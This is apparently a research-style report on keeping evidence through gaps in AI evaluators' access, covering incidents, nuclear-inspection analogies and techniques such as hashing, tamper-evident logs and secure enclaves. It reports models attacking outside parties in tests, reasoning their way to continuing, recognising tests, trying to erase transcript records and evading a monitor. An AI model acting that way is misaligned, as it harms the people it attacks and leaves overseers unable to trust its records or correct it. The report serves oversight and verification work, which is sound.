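The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. All of the arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

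This experiment could test a cause, which reading a transcript cannot do. It required the original transcript, the model's full reasoning and a working copy of the model. METR had the transcript and the reasoning for OpenAI's research model, but not a working copy.

### Why later models behaved better

Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covered the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs that involved unsanctioned actions. The two organisations used different methods and agreed on the main facts. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models to be much less aggressive.

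AISI's figures come from a second experiment, in which it put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent |
| Opus 5 | 1 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent |
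| Opus 5.5 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent |

Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to its models' improvement. AISI says it cannot tell, because the newer models also showed much more evaluation awareness. In just 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test.

If a model never attacks when it recognises a test, then by a rough calculation Mythos 5 attacked in about 61 percent of the runs in which it suspected nothing. If Mythos 5.1 had the same underlying tendency, it would have had to recognise more than 99 percent of the tests for awareness alone to bring its attack rate down to 0.3 percent. Such a high recognition rate may still be possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and one tool generated all the scenarios, which could have made them easier to recognise.

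The models' stated reasons don't settle the question either. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles for stopping short of an attack, while Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Better training would produce the second kind of reasoning, but so would a model's attempt to look good in a test.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and the two organisations disagree less than they seem to, since each put its view tentatively. Unlike AISI, Anthropic also knows how the models were trained. On the published evidence, AISI's caution is the safer position, particularly for anyone deciding whether a newer model needs less supervision. Records of how the newer models behave in ordinary work, where they have less reason to suspect a test, would be better evidence than more simulations.

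GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32 percent, by contrast, may overstate how often it would do the same to a real target, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

### Five kinds of record

Anyone investigating a gap in access would look for much the same evidence that METR and AISI used, and its usefulness would depend on who had kept it.

| Evidence | Usual holder | How long it lasts | Later authentication |
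|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and reasoning traces | The developer, or the evaluator for its own tests | As long as the holder chooses, though a reset can erase parts at once | Partial, by matching them with other records |
| Access and job logs | The developer and its cloud provider | Hours to months under common default settings | Difficult, unless an outsider has an early copy |
| Code history | The developer | Years, unless someone rewrites it | Good, if an outsider noted an identifier beforehand |
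| Staff testimony | Current and former employees | Memories fade within months, and people leave | Only by comparing accounts with each other and with documents |
| Outside traces | Websites, network operators and victims | Days to years, depending on the holder and any clean-up | Often good, because the holder is independent |

Transcripts are the fullest record of what a model did. Reasoning traces add the model's account of why it acted, but they come from the model under investigation, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that it is unclear how anyone could verify them. In an earlier incident, an Anthropic monitor that reviewed transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Future traces may be even less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several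 properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Access and job logs are more useful for questions about the developer's own conduct. They can show who used a model, when, and on how many chips, which is most of what an outsider would need to reconstruct its internal deployment. They are also the easiest records to lose by accident. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run jobs on large groups of machines, deletes its event records after an hour by default. Amazon's cloud service shows customers 90 days of account activity unless they arrange to store more. Developers may well keep their own logs for longer, but an evaluator who returns after four months cannot count on it. A company can also edit an ordinary log, so some engineers favour tamper-evident ones.

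Code history lasts longer and is harder to falsify. Git, the standard system for tracking code, gives each saved change an identifier calculated from its contents and the identifier of the change before it. Editing an old change alters its identifier and every later one. An evaluator who noted the latest identifier before a gap can later check whether anyone has rewritten the history up to that point. But developers can put any date on their changes, and the history does not show which version of the code ran.

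Staff can explain the other records and point to matters nobody thought to ask about. Several researchers METR interviewed said the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, well before the dates OpenAI had chosen. Testimony may also be the only evidence of a spoken warning. The value of testimony depends on whether the employer lets staff speak freely. Investigators should try to interview them separately and soon.

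Outside traces are the best check on a developer's account. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts matched this. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite work by Transluce, a research organisation, which found signs of early rogue agent activity on a public website that scans other sites. But outside traces can disappear for good reasons. AISI worked with GitHub, the platform where the malicious code had appeared, to remove what the agent had left there. This protected users, but later investigators will have to rely on whatever copies AISI and GitHub kept. A developer that uses a model only on its own machines leaves almost no outside traces, so this evidence helps least with internal deployment.

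### Showing that nothing happened

Showing that no incident occurred requires a complete set of transcripts and a search that would have found any incident in them. Anthropic's first attempt to show this, in the summer of 2026, did not meet that standard.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which its models might have reached the internet by mistake. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Among them it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

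Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the July search provided, but it still depends on whether the first scan flagged the right transcripts and Claude judged them correctly. METR found that its automated search for faked commands had missed some it already knew about. AISI has the same problem with its past tests. By August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

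When outsiders have no transcripts for part of a period, the most they can do is estimate what they might have missed. Suppose they can observe a developer on 72 days of a 90-day quarter and miss the other 18. If one incident happens on a random day, the chance that it escapes them is

18 ÷ 90 = 20 percent

If observers have 80 percent coverage and three independent incidents occur, the chance that they miss all three is 0.2³, or less than 1 percent, but the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. They would therefore very probably discover a recurring problem, but they could easily undercount the incidents.

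Longer incidents are harder to miss. The period METR studied most closely at OpenAI lasted seven days. A seven-day incident could start on any of 84 days in the quarter, and only 12 of those starting dates would put it entirely inside a single 18-day gap, so the chance of missing it completely is about 14 percent. If the 18 missed days were scattered singly through the quarter, the chance would be zero. These figures assume that observers notice every incident on the days they are watching. If they notice only nine in ten, their chance of detecting a one-day incident falls from 80 percent to 72 percent.

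These figures hold only if the incident's timing is unrelated to the gap. A developer knows when an evaluator's access has ended and could schedule a sensitive training run or an unapproved use of a model for those 18 days. The evaluator would then be certain to miss it, despite 80 percent coverage, and would also miss it in a two-day gap if two days were enough. Unannounced checks would help, because the developer could no longer be sure when nobody was looking.

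Models, too, may try to choose when parts of the record are lost. Some of the agents at OpenAI tried to trigger the resets that erased recent entries from their transcripts, though METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July.

If records were kept throughout the gap and the developer could not alter them, outsiders could later use them to examine the missing 18 days. Without such records, a developer that did nothing wrong may be unable to prove it, and outsiders who assume the worst risk repeating the mistake governments made about Iraq.

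## How far the comparison with nuclear material holds

What happened in Iran, North Korea and Iraq is a useful guide for AI evaluators only if the two kinds of inspection are alike in the ways that matter. The argument that they are has four steps:

1. Evaluators, like nuclear inspectors, rely on earlier findings that they cannot constantly repeat.
2. After a gap, evaluators can no longer measure some of what they missed.
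3. A gap therefore costs more than its length.
4. Access arrangements should therefore preserve evidence as well as permit visits.

This argument is an inference from the nuclear cases and from the events of 2026. Published work mostly compares nuclear and AI verification in general, with much less on evaluators who lose access. Several critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether.

### Comparisons that researchers have made

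*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a possible model, and verification is a recurring theme, usually in connection with a future agreement between states.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether states could verify an AI treaty. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. This record offers limited reassurance because there are few known attempts at serious violations under those systems. Weaker systems did fail, including safeguards agreements without an Additional Protocol, which missed secret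 nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

Baker draws "qualified optimism" from this record about one kind of AI agreement, which would set rules for training large models on specialised chips. The chips would contain mechanisms such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, and inspectors would check that these were present and intact. Baker argues that, with preparation, the main problems would be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators managed to solve. Researchers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and states would have to start with a limited system and extend it later. The IAEA grew this way, starting with a safeguards system that covered only research and experimental reactors.

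This optimism is about hardware. AI evaluators mostly examine software, and Baker notes that nuclear arms control has no obvious counterpart to that.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She lists 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looks for a counterpart to each in AI. She considers whether each would be feasible technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon. She discusses three at length:

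| IAEA tool | Possible AI counterpart | Krawec's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of news, research, trade announcements and social media | A public database of model releases, research, leaks, patents and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states report more than they have to | Developers publish more about their computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium | It depends on the companies' willingness |
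| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low | It requires a central body with the power to demand it |

Krawec rated these tools by how easy they would be to introduce. The order nearly reverses if they are ranked by how well they would bridge a gap in access. A public database would keep working after a developer shut evaluators out, but it would be about as informative as satellite pictures of Yongbyon. A dispute that ended access could also end voluntary reports. Only the hardware list would provide a baseline, and it would cover the machines but not the models running on them.

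She also recommends comparing separate streams of information, as the IAEA does. For AI, these would be open sources, voluntary disclosures and outsiders' own measurements. When a developer ends the outside measurements, it may continue to make disclosures, but outsiders have much less to check them against.

### What the critics are arguing against

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study technology and security, give three reasons for rejecting the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). First, AI is useful for almost everything, whereas nuclear fission matters politically mainly because of the bomb. Second, a few governments can withhold enriched uranium and plutonium, but AI has no equivalent ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, and better algorithms can make up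 for some of the missing hardware. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees. Horowitz and Kahn regard the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which cannot work without something to withhold. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

These are good reasons to doubt that an agency could stop AI from spreading, but an evaluator who has lost access has almost the opposite problem. The weights of a closed frontier model are on servers the developer controls, so the developer can exclude everyone else very effectively. If a developer publishes the weights, Horowitz and Kahn are right that nobody can get them back, but evaluators then have their own copy, so the developer cannot cut off their access.

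The IAEA can work out how often to inspect because it has estimates of how much material a bomb needs and how long a state would take to make one. According to Baker, the interval is typically one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. AI evaluators have no comparable figures, so they cannot calculate how long a gap in access they can tolerate.

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) objects that nobody has established a credible way that AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only once they agree on a threat. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises two of his other points, that private companies dominate AI and that AI is hard to safeguard because it is intangible. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) also contrast software with nuclear material,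 which leaves detectable traces.

The lack of agreement helps explain why no treaty requires developers to admit evaluators. It does not show that gaps in access are harmless, because evaluators already work, and lose access, without a treaty. The objection that software is intangible is more serious because it affects what evaluators can find out after a gap.

Some supporters of an international inspectorate would also choose a different model. Uppsala University (2026) proposes a new body based on the organisations that monitor chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Unusual computing patterns would trigger its inspections automatically, so no state would have to accuse another.

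Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even if the two things compared are not closely similar. People can use it to borrow concepts, avoid repeating failed policies and consider bolder options. Continuity of knowledge is one such borrowed concept. It helps evaluators ask what they lose when their access is interrupted, but the answer depends on facts about AI.

### Relying on earlier findings

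Seals and cameras let a nuclear inspector rely on an old measurement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes something similar for AI, where developers freeze a model's weights before release, so an evaluation remains valid until the next update. Repeat evaluations, which Britain's AI Security Institute considers essential for tracking capabilities and safeguards over time, can reveal a change only if the earlier results are still available.

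But those earlier results may be too weak to rely on. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often have to share a single rate-limited connection to a model with other testers, and reach their usage caps before they can run a large evaluation. Models have also learned to recognise tests and may behave differently during them, whereas a cylinder of uranium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is in the room. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Rost sees a basic difference from nuclear inspection, in that an inspector can weigh a cylinder without being as capable as the people who filled it, while an evaluator may struggle to judge a system more capable than any human.

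This limits which findings evaluators can use after an interruption. An inspector's rough measurement can still serve as a baseline, and so can a rough capability score if the evaluator kept the raw results. A finding that a model behaves well is a less reliable baseline, because the model may have recognised the test. Just as sealing a container doesn't establish what is in it, preserving such a result doesn't establish how the model behaves when it isn't being tested.

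Evaluators also usually have nothing like a seal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that developers disclose little about how often they update their models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. Evaluators therefore rely on earlier findings with less justification than nuclear inspectors have.

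That justification would become weaker still if developers let released models keep learning from their users, because the weights would start to differ from the tested ones as soon as the model was released. The Initiative thought in January 2026 that this was some way off for frontier models. If it happens, a gap in access will do more damage, because the evaluator will miss versions of the model that nobody may have saved.

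### Copies, checkpoints and traces

A saved checkpoint preserves evidence better than nuclear material does. A fuel rod changes as it burns, so nobody can test it as it was two years ago, whereas a checkpoint saved two years ago still contains exactly the same numbers. Evaluators can also test identical copies of a checkpoint at the same time and replace any copy they ruin by retraining it. If developers kept every checkpoint and let evaluators run them with the original software, a gap in access would lose very little knowledge of what the models could do. This advantage is an inference from how the two kinds of evidence work, and it is a reason not to treat every gap in AI access as a permanent loss.

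The same ease of copying makes theft harder to detect. Uranium is conserved, so if someone takes 8 kg from a store, the store holds 8 kg less and a later measurement can reveal the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so the closing stock is the same whether or not anyone copied it. The accounting equation behind nuclear safeguards therefore does not work for weights.

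Copying can also be very fast. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes. Unless the copy is later found, only a record made at the time would show that the transfer had happened.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists knowing about every running copy of a model as a condition for overseeing it. Hatz cites earlier work on chips, which found that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

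Nuclear work also leaves particles behind. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that AI will offer an equivalent, and Baker finds no obvious counterpart to environmental sampling. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces distinguishing permitted from prohibited computations. Data centres give off heat, and Krawec suggests studying whether thermal images could be used to estimate their energy use. But heat, like the steam at Yongbyon, would show only that the machines were running, not which computations they were performing.

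### When a gap costs more than its length

Whether an evaluator loses more than the missing days to a gap in access depends on what it wants to know. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 69 days before Mythos 5.2. An evaluator that started testing on release day and took 20 business days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues proposed, would have finished with 41 days left before the next model. A 17-day delay would have reduced this to 24 days, so an evaluator that wanted up-to-date knowledge of the latest model would have lost only those 17 days. A delay of 41 days or more, however, would have left it with no up-to-date finding before the next release.

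Because AI models are replaced quickly, many losses also matter less over time. The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so plutonium that North Korea hid in 1992 could be in a weapon today. By 2028 few people will need to know exactly how well Mythos 5.1 could write code in September 2026.

Other questions still matter after a model is retired. An unrecorded week in June 2026 would weaken a developer's claim that none of its models escaped its controls that year, even if it had since retired them all. Evaluators also need old results to measure whether progress is accelerating. And if someone stole the weights during the gap, the thief still has them when the evaluator regains access.

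Late discovery also leaves less time to respond. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Daley writes that the agreement "provides information, not a warning" if monitors detect a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

The claim that a gap in access does more damage than its length suggests is right for theft, internal conduct and long-term trends, but mostly wrong for the abilities of the newest model.

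### Preserving evidence without exposing secrets

Daley also provides the most serious objection to preserving more evidence, which is that records that reassure one side can expose the other's secrets. A series of reports on chip use, for instance, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Fearing such exposure, the inspected side restricts its data, and the resulting uncertainty leads the other side to demand more access. Better analysis can make this worse. The inspected side also has to worry about what future AI systems could extract from stored data, so by that reasoning a record becomes more dangerous the longer someone keeps it.

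Daley is writing about rival states. An evaluator is usually less threatening to a developer than China is to the United States, but the developer still has trade secrets to protect, and a hostile state could steal an evaluator's archive.

Inspectors have found ways to examine one thing without seeing everything around it. Baker describes how a soft cover over the front of an opened missile let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design, under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia. Daley wants AI monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from other information in a similar way, and to let the inspected side check what inspectors collected. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. A sealed log may help an evaluator because it exposes little until both sides agree to open it.

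Proposals differ greatly in how much monitoring they require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says verification would probably need continuous on-site monitoring, or else chips would have to stay off until remote methods mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Keeping checkpoints and logs through a gap in access requires much less than continuous monitoring or verification.

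No technical analysis can settle how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required such inspections.

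Good records also leave some disputes open. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage observed in June 2025 that people generally agreed on the facts in Iran, but that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether the country had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, logs might show that a developer ran a model without its usual monitoring for a week, but people could still disagree about why.

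The case for preserving evidence does not depend on the nuclear comparison. Horowitz and Kahn worry that work on nuclear-style proposals takes effort away from more practical ones, but ICAO, one of the bodies they recommend as a model, also requires evidence to be preserved. Under its standards, the country where an aircraft crashes must protect the evidence, and large airliners must carry flight recorders.

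## Technical ways to preserve evidence through a gap

AI developers and their evaluators could preserve evidence through a gap in access by combining five methods: keeping old model weights, taking fingerprints of files, keeping logs that nobody can edit unnoticed, running tests inside secure hardware, and archiving the evaluator's own work. Together, these could provide a similar benefit to a flight recorder, which runs on every flight although investigators will need very few of the recordings, but they are more complicated. Companies or researchers have tried versions of all five, some only on a small scale.

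### Keeping the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including research on older models, users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare.

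Evaluators can use preserved weights to check claims about what a model could do at an earlier date, but only if the developer gives them access. Anthropic's promise does not include such access. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a released model, after which requests to the model fail. Claude Opus 4.5 got its notice on 23 November 2026, for retirement on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. An evaluator that lost access on the day of the notice and regained it 60 days later would find the model retired.

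The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, and to others on request through its API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit to doing the same for other models, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number. That is a fair reason not to serve every old model to the public, but a weaker one for refusing an evaluator, who might need an old model for only two weeks.

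The promise also may not cover a checkpoint that a few staff tried for a week, because such brief testing might not count as significant internal use. Weights alone will not reproduce a product without its system prompt, classifiers and serving software. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company ceases to exist.

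OpenAI is not known to have made an equivalent promise. Its 2026 announcement, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, addresses access, stating that several models would leave ChatGPT but remain available through the API.

Outsiders currently have to take Anthropic's word that it still has the files. Cryptographers have developed proofs of retrievability, which let the holder of a file show that it still has the whole file without sending it to anyone. But a developer could pass such a check while storing the wrong file, so someone first has to establish which file is the model.

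### Fingerprints of weights, tests and results

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called the file's fingerprint. Changing one weight out of a trillion produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. An evaluator that holds a checkpoint's fingerprint can therefore recognise the checkpoint years later. If the fingerprint still matches after a gap, the evaluator's earlier findings about what those weights could do still apply.

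Unlike an IAEA seal, though, a fingerprint gives no sign that someone has copied the file.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a commitment must be binding, so that the developer cannot later produce a different file that matches it, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents. A plain fingerprint does not always hide the contents. If an hourly log contained only the words "no jobs ran", an outsider could take the fingerprint of that phrase and see whether it matched. The usual solution is to add a long random number to the file before taking the fingerprint. The developer must then keep both the number and the file.

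Evaluators can make commitments too. An evaluator that deposits a fingerprint of its private test questions before a gap can show afterwards that it did not swap in harder ones after falling out with the developer. A fingerprint of its results would show that it had not revised them. Anthropic used the same method when it announced Mythos Preview. It published hashes of the details of many software vulnerabilities the model had found, and said it would reveal the details once the flaws were fixed.

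Fingerprints can cause false alarms. If a developer compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, the compressed model behaves almost identically but has a different fingerprint, so the evaluator needs proof that it was made from the original.

A fingerprint can also fail because it was taken from the wrong file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to check, with little computation, that an answer came from the weights a developer committed to. The checker picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and tests whether the developer's claimed calculations along it are consistent. But the method assumes that the developer committed to the right weights. The evaluator can best establish this while it still has access, by watching the developer take the fingerprint and comparing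 the file's answers with those of the model it is testing.

### Logs that nobody can edit unnoticed

Logs can support claims about what a developer or its models did and, if they are complete enough, claims that something did not happen. A tamper-evident log exposes later edits in the same way as Git does for code, by including each period's fingerprint in the next:

fingerprint for hour n = hash(log for hour n + fingerprint for hour n − 1)

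The developer could still rewrite the log and recalculate all the fingerprints, so the method works only if an outsider holds a copy of at least one later fingerprint.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a chain of this kind for training runs. Each time training adjusts the weights, their program records a compact summary of the weights before and after, and a fingerprint of the data used. It also repeats a random sample of these steps to check that the declared training procedure produces the recorded change. On a model with about 2 billion weights, the program slowed training by up to 19 percent and increased memory use by up to 11 percent.

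A checker can use the finished chain to look for a particular text in the training data, so an evaluator could find out whether its private questions had leaked into a model during a gap. However, the checker needs the model's weights, so a trusted intermediary would have to check closed models. Frontier models are also far larger than any Liu and Sharma tried. The fast version of their system assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machines, which is a strong assumption when the developer has good reason to cheat.

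### Tests inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even from the machine's owner. The computer's chip contains a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. When the enclave starts, the chip takes fingerprints of the software it has loaded and signs them with a key derived from that secret, producing a statement called an attestation. The developer and the evaluator can each check the attestation before sending in the model weights and the test questions, so neither sees the other's files.

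*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to produce a lasting record of a test. The enclave signs a statement that ties the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test questions to the final score, and publishes it in a public log. Years later, anyone could confirm that a particular file had received a particular score, even if the two organisations were no longer in contact. The enclave can also compress a model and sign a statement linking the two versions, which solves the false-alarm problem with fingerprints.

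The prototype ran a compressed version of a small Llama model on ordinary processors and produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with about 200 on a graphics chip with no enclave. Newer chips have removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that protection slowed a well-configured model by only 1 to 3 percent, although poor configurations lost 30 to 40 percent of their speed and training lost 10 to 13 percent. Their employer, Confidential.ai, works in this field, and they measured only the protection's effect on speed, not whether it works.

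*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported a trial with a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model on questions from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions. Google kept a good deal of control, because some of its code was too hard to convert into a form that AVERI could inspect, and the trial relied on Google's own service to sign and verify the attestation.

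Secure hardware does not keep access open either. Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off, and in this design the parties shut it down after the test. A signed result would survive, but an evaluator with another question would need a new enclave and the developer's consent.

Physical access is a more serious problem. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which an attacker compromises the operating system and fits a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. The attack takes three minutes and works on enclaves from all three main manufacturers, after which nobody can trust the enclave. Enclaves were designed largely to protect a customer from a cloud company, but a developer that hosts its own evaluation has both the machine and a reason to interfere with it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same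 test on hardware from several manufacturers. Forging a result would then require defeating all of the hardware, but the model and the questions would be easier to steal, because breaking into any one machine would be enough.

### The evaluator's own archive

An evaluator can usually save its own test records without anyone's help, which preserves the earlier results for a before-and-after comparison. METR was able to correct its time horizons in March 2026 because it had kept the results of old runs, and Britain's AI Security Institute could reconstruct its July incident because it had kept the transcripts.

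A useful archive must include the full transcripts, the test questions, the scaffold, the grading instructions, the exact name of the model, the date and every setting, as well as the scores. Someone should also check from time to time that the old scaffold still runs.

Even a complete archive may describe a test that nobody can repeat. In October 2026 Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from a new version of its API. Earlier versions still accept these settings, but not for most models from Opus 4.7 onwards. An evaluator that ran all its tests at temperature zero can repeat them on Opus 4.6 through an old version of the API, but cannot use that setting on most newer models. The best text-only test for whether a model has changed also requires control of the temperature, so evaluators cannot run it on those models through the ordinary API.

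METR had to leave OpenAI's transcripts behind when it finished investigating the Hugging Face attack, and later could not check a detail it doubted. If an agreement forbids an evaluator from taking files away, the evaluator could at least ask to keep cryptographic hashes of them. If it ever saw the files again, it could use the hashes to check whether they had changed.

### Capturing first and examining later

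These methods work best if the developer starts recording before anyone knows which records will matter. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system based on this idea. The system is designed with rival states in mind and has not been built, though companies already sell some of its components.

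Small devices on a data centre's network cables would copy incoming and outgoing traffic and immediately send its fingerprints to the outside inspector. The developer would keep the traffic itself. At any later date, the inspector could choose fingerprints at random and require the developer to put the matching data into a sealed-off computing environment at the same site. There, machines trusted by each side would rerun the work and compare results. Only a short, agreed verdict would leave the building.

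The inspector therefore never needs to see most of the data and can delay the examination for months. It can also re-examine old records with better software, which makes cheating riskier because a cheat would have to predict what future software could detect.

Iran's arrangement with the IAEA in 2021 and 2022 worked partly this way, since the cameras recorded images for the agency to examine later. But the agency received nothing in the meantime, and at Karaj the agency took more than two months to learn that a storage medium was missing. If each camera had sent out a fingerprint of its images every hour, which would have revealed nothing about the centrifuges, the agency would have known within an hour or two that a camera had stopped, and could later have checked that nobody had altered the images.

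The fingerprints would not have preserved the recordings themselves, though. If the strikes of June 2025 destroyed the recordings, a complete set of fingerprints would now prove only that the recordings had existed.

A neutral custodian could hold fingerprints of the files, adding an independent date and a copy that neither side can alter. This would protect the developer and the evaluator from each other's false claims. If the custodian also held an encrypted copy of the files, the evidence could survive a fire, a bankruptcy or one side changing its mind. The parties could split the key into three shares, one for each side and one for the custodian, so that any two could open the files together. That arrangement would keep the custodian from reading the files alone and the developer from blocking access alone.

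Cankaya prefers to keep all confidential data, even encrypted data, on the developer's site. This reduces the risk of theft but lets the developer destroy the evidence. For most AI evaluations, depositing off-site fingerprints of everything and encrypted copies of the logs seems a sensible compromise. The weights are a much more attractive target for theft, so one well-guarded copy at the developer may be enough.

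### Sixty days without access

Suppose a developer and an evaluator together take the fingerprint of checkpoint A and deposit it with a custodian. The developer also starts a log of every job it runs on its main computing clusters. Each entry records the model's fingerprint, the account that started the job, when it ran, how many chips it used and whether it had internet access. Every hour, the developer sends the custodian a fingerprint of the log.

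The evaluator then loses access for 60 days. Over that time the custodian should receive 60 × 24 = 1,440 fingerprints, or about 46 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. It receives 1,437, because three in a row are missing on day 23.

| Question when the evaluator returns | What it needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer commit to a log for every hour? | The deposit alone | No, three hours are missing |
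| Is the file now labelled A the one from before the gap? | The developer's file | Yes, if the fingerprint matches |
| What could A do before the gap? | The file and the original settings | The evaluator can run its tests now |
| Which models ran during the gap? | The log files | A until day 17, then B, with C in internal use from day 20 to day 35 |
| What could C do? | C's weights, which the developer has deleted | Mostly closed, though saved transcripts might help |
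| What ran during the missing hours? | A log that nobody made | Closed, unless other traces survive |
| Did an engineer warn a manager about C in conversation? | Testimony | The log cannot help |

The deposit alone is enough to answer only the first question. It is still useful, because the custodian could have asked about the missing hours on day 23, while staff remembered them and other systems still held their own records.

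Once the developer hands over the log files, a computer can quickly check all 1,437 against their fingerprints. If one is missing or does not match, the developer has failed the check. Verifying that the entries are true takes longer. Suppose the logs list 200,000 runs of a model, with saved inputs and outputs, and the evaluator reruns a random sample. If a share p of the entries is false, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is

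1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

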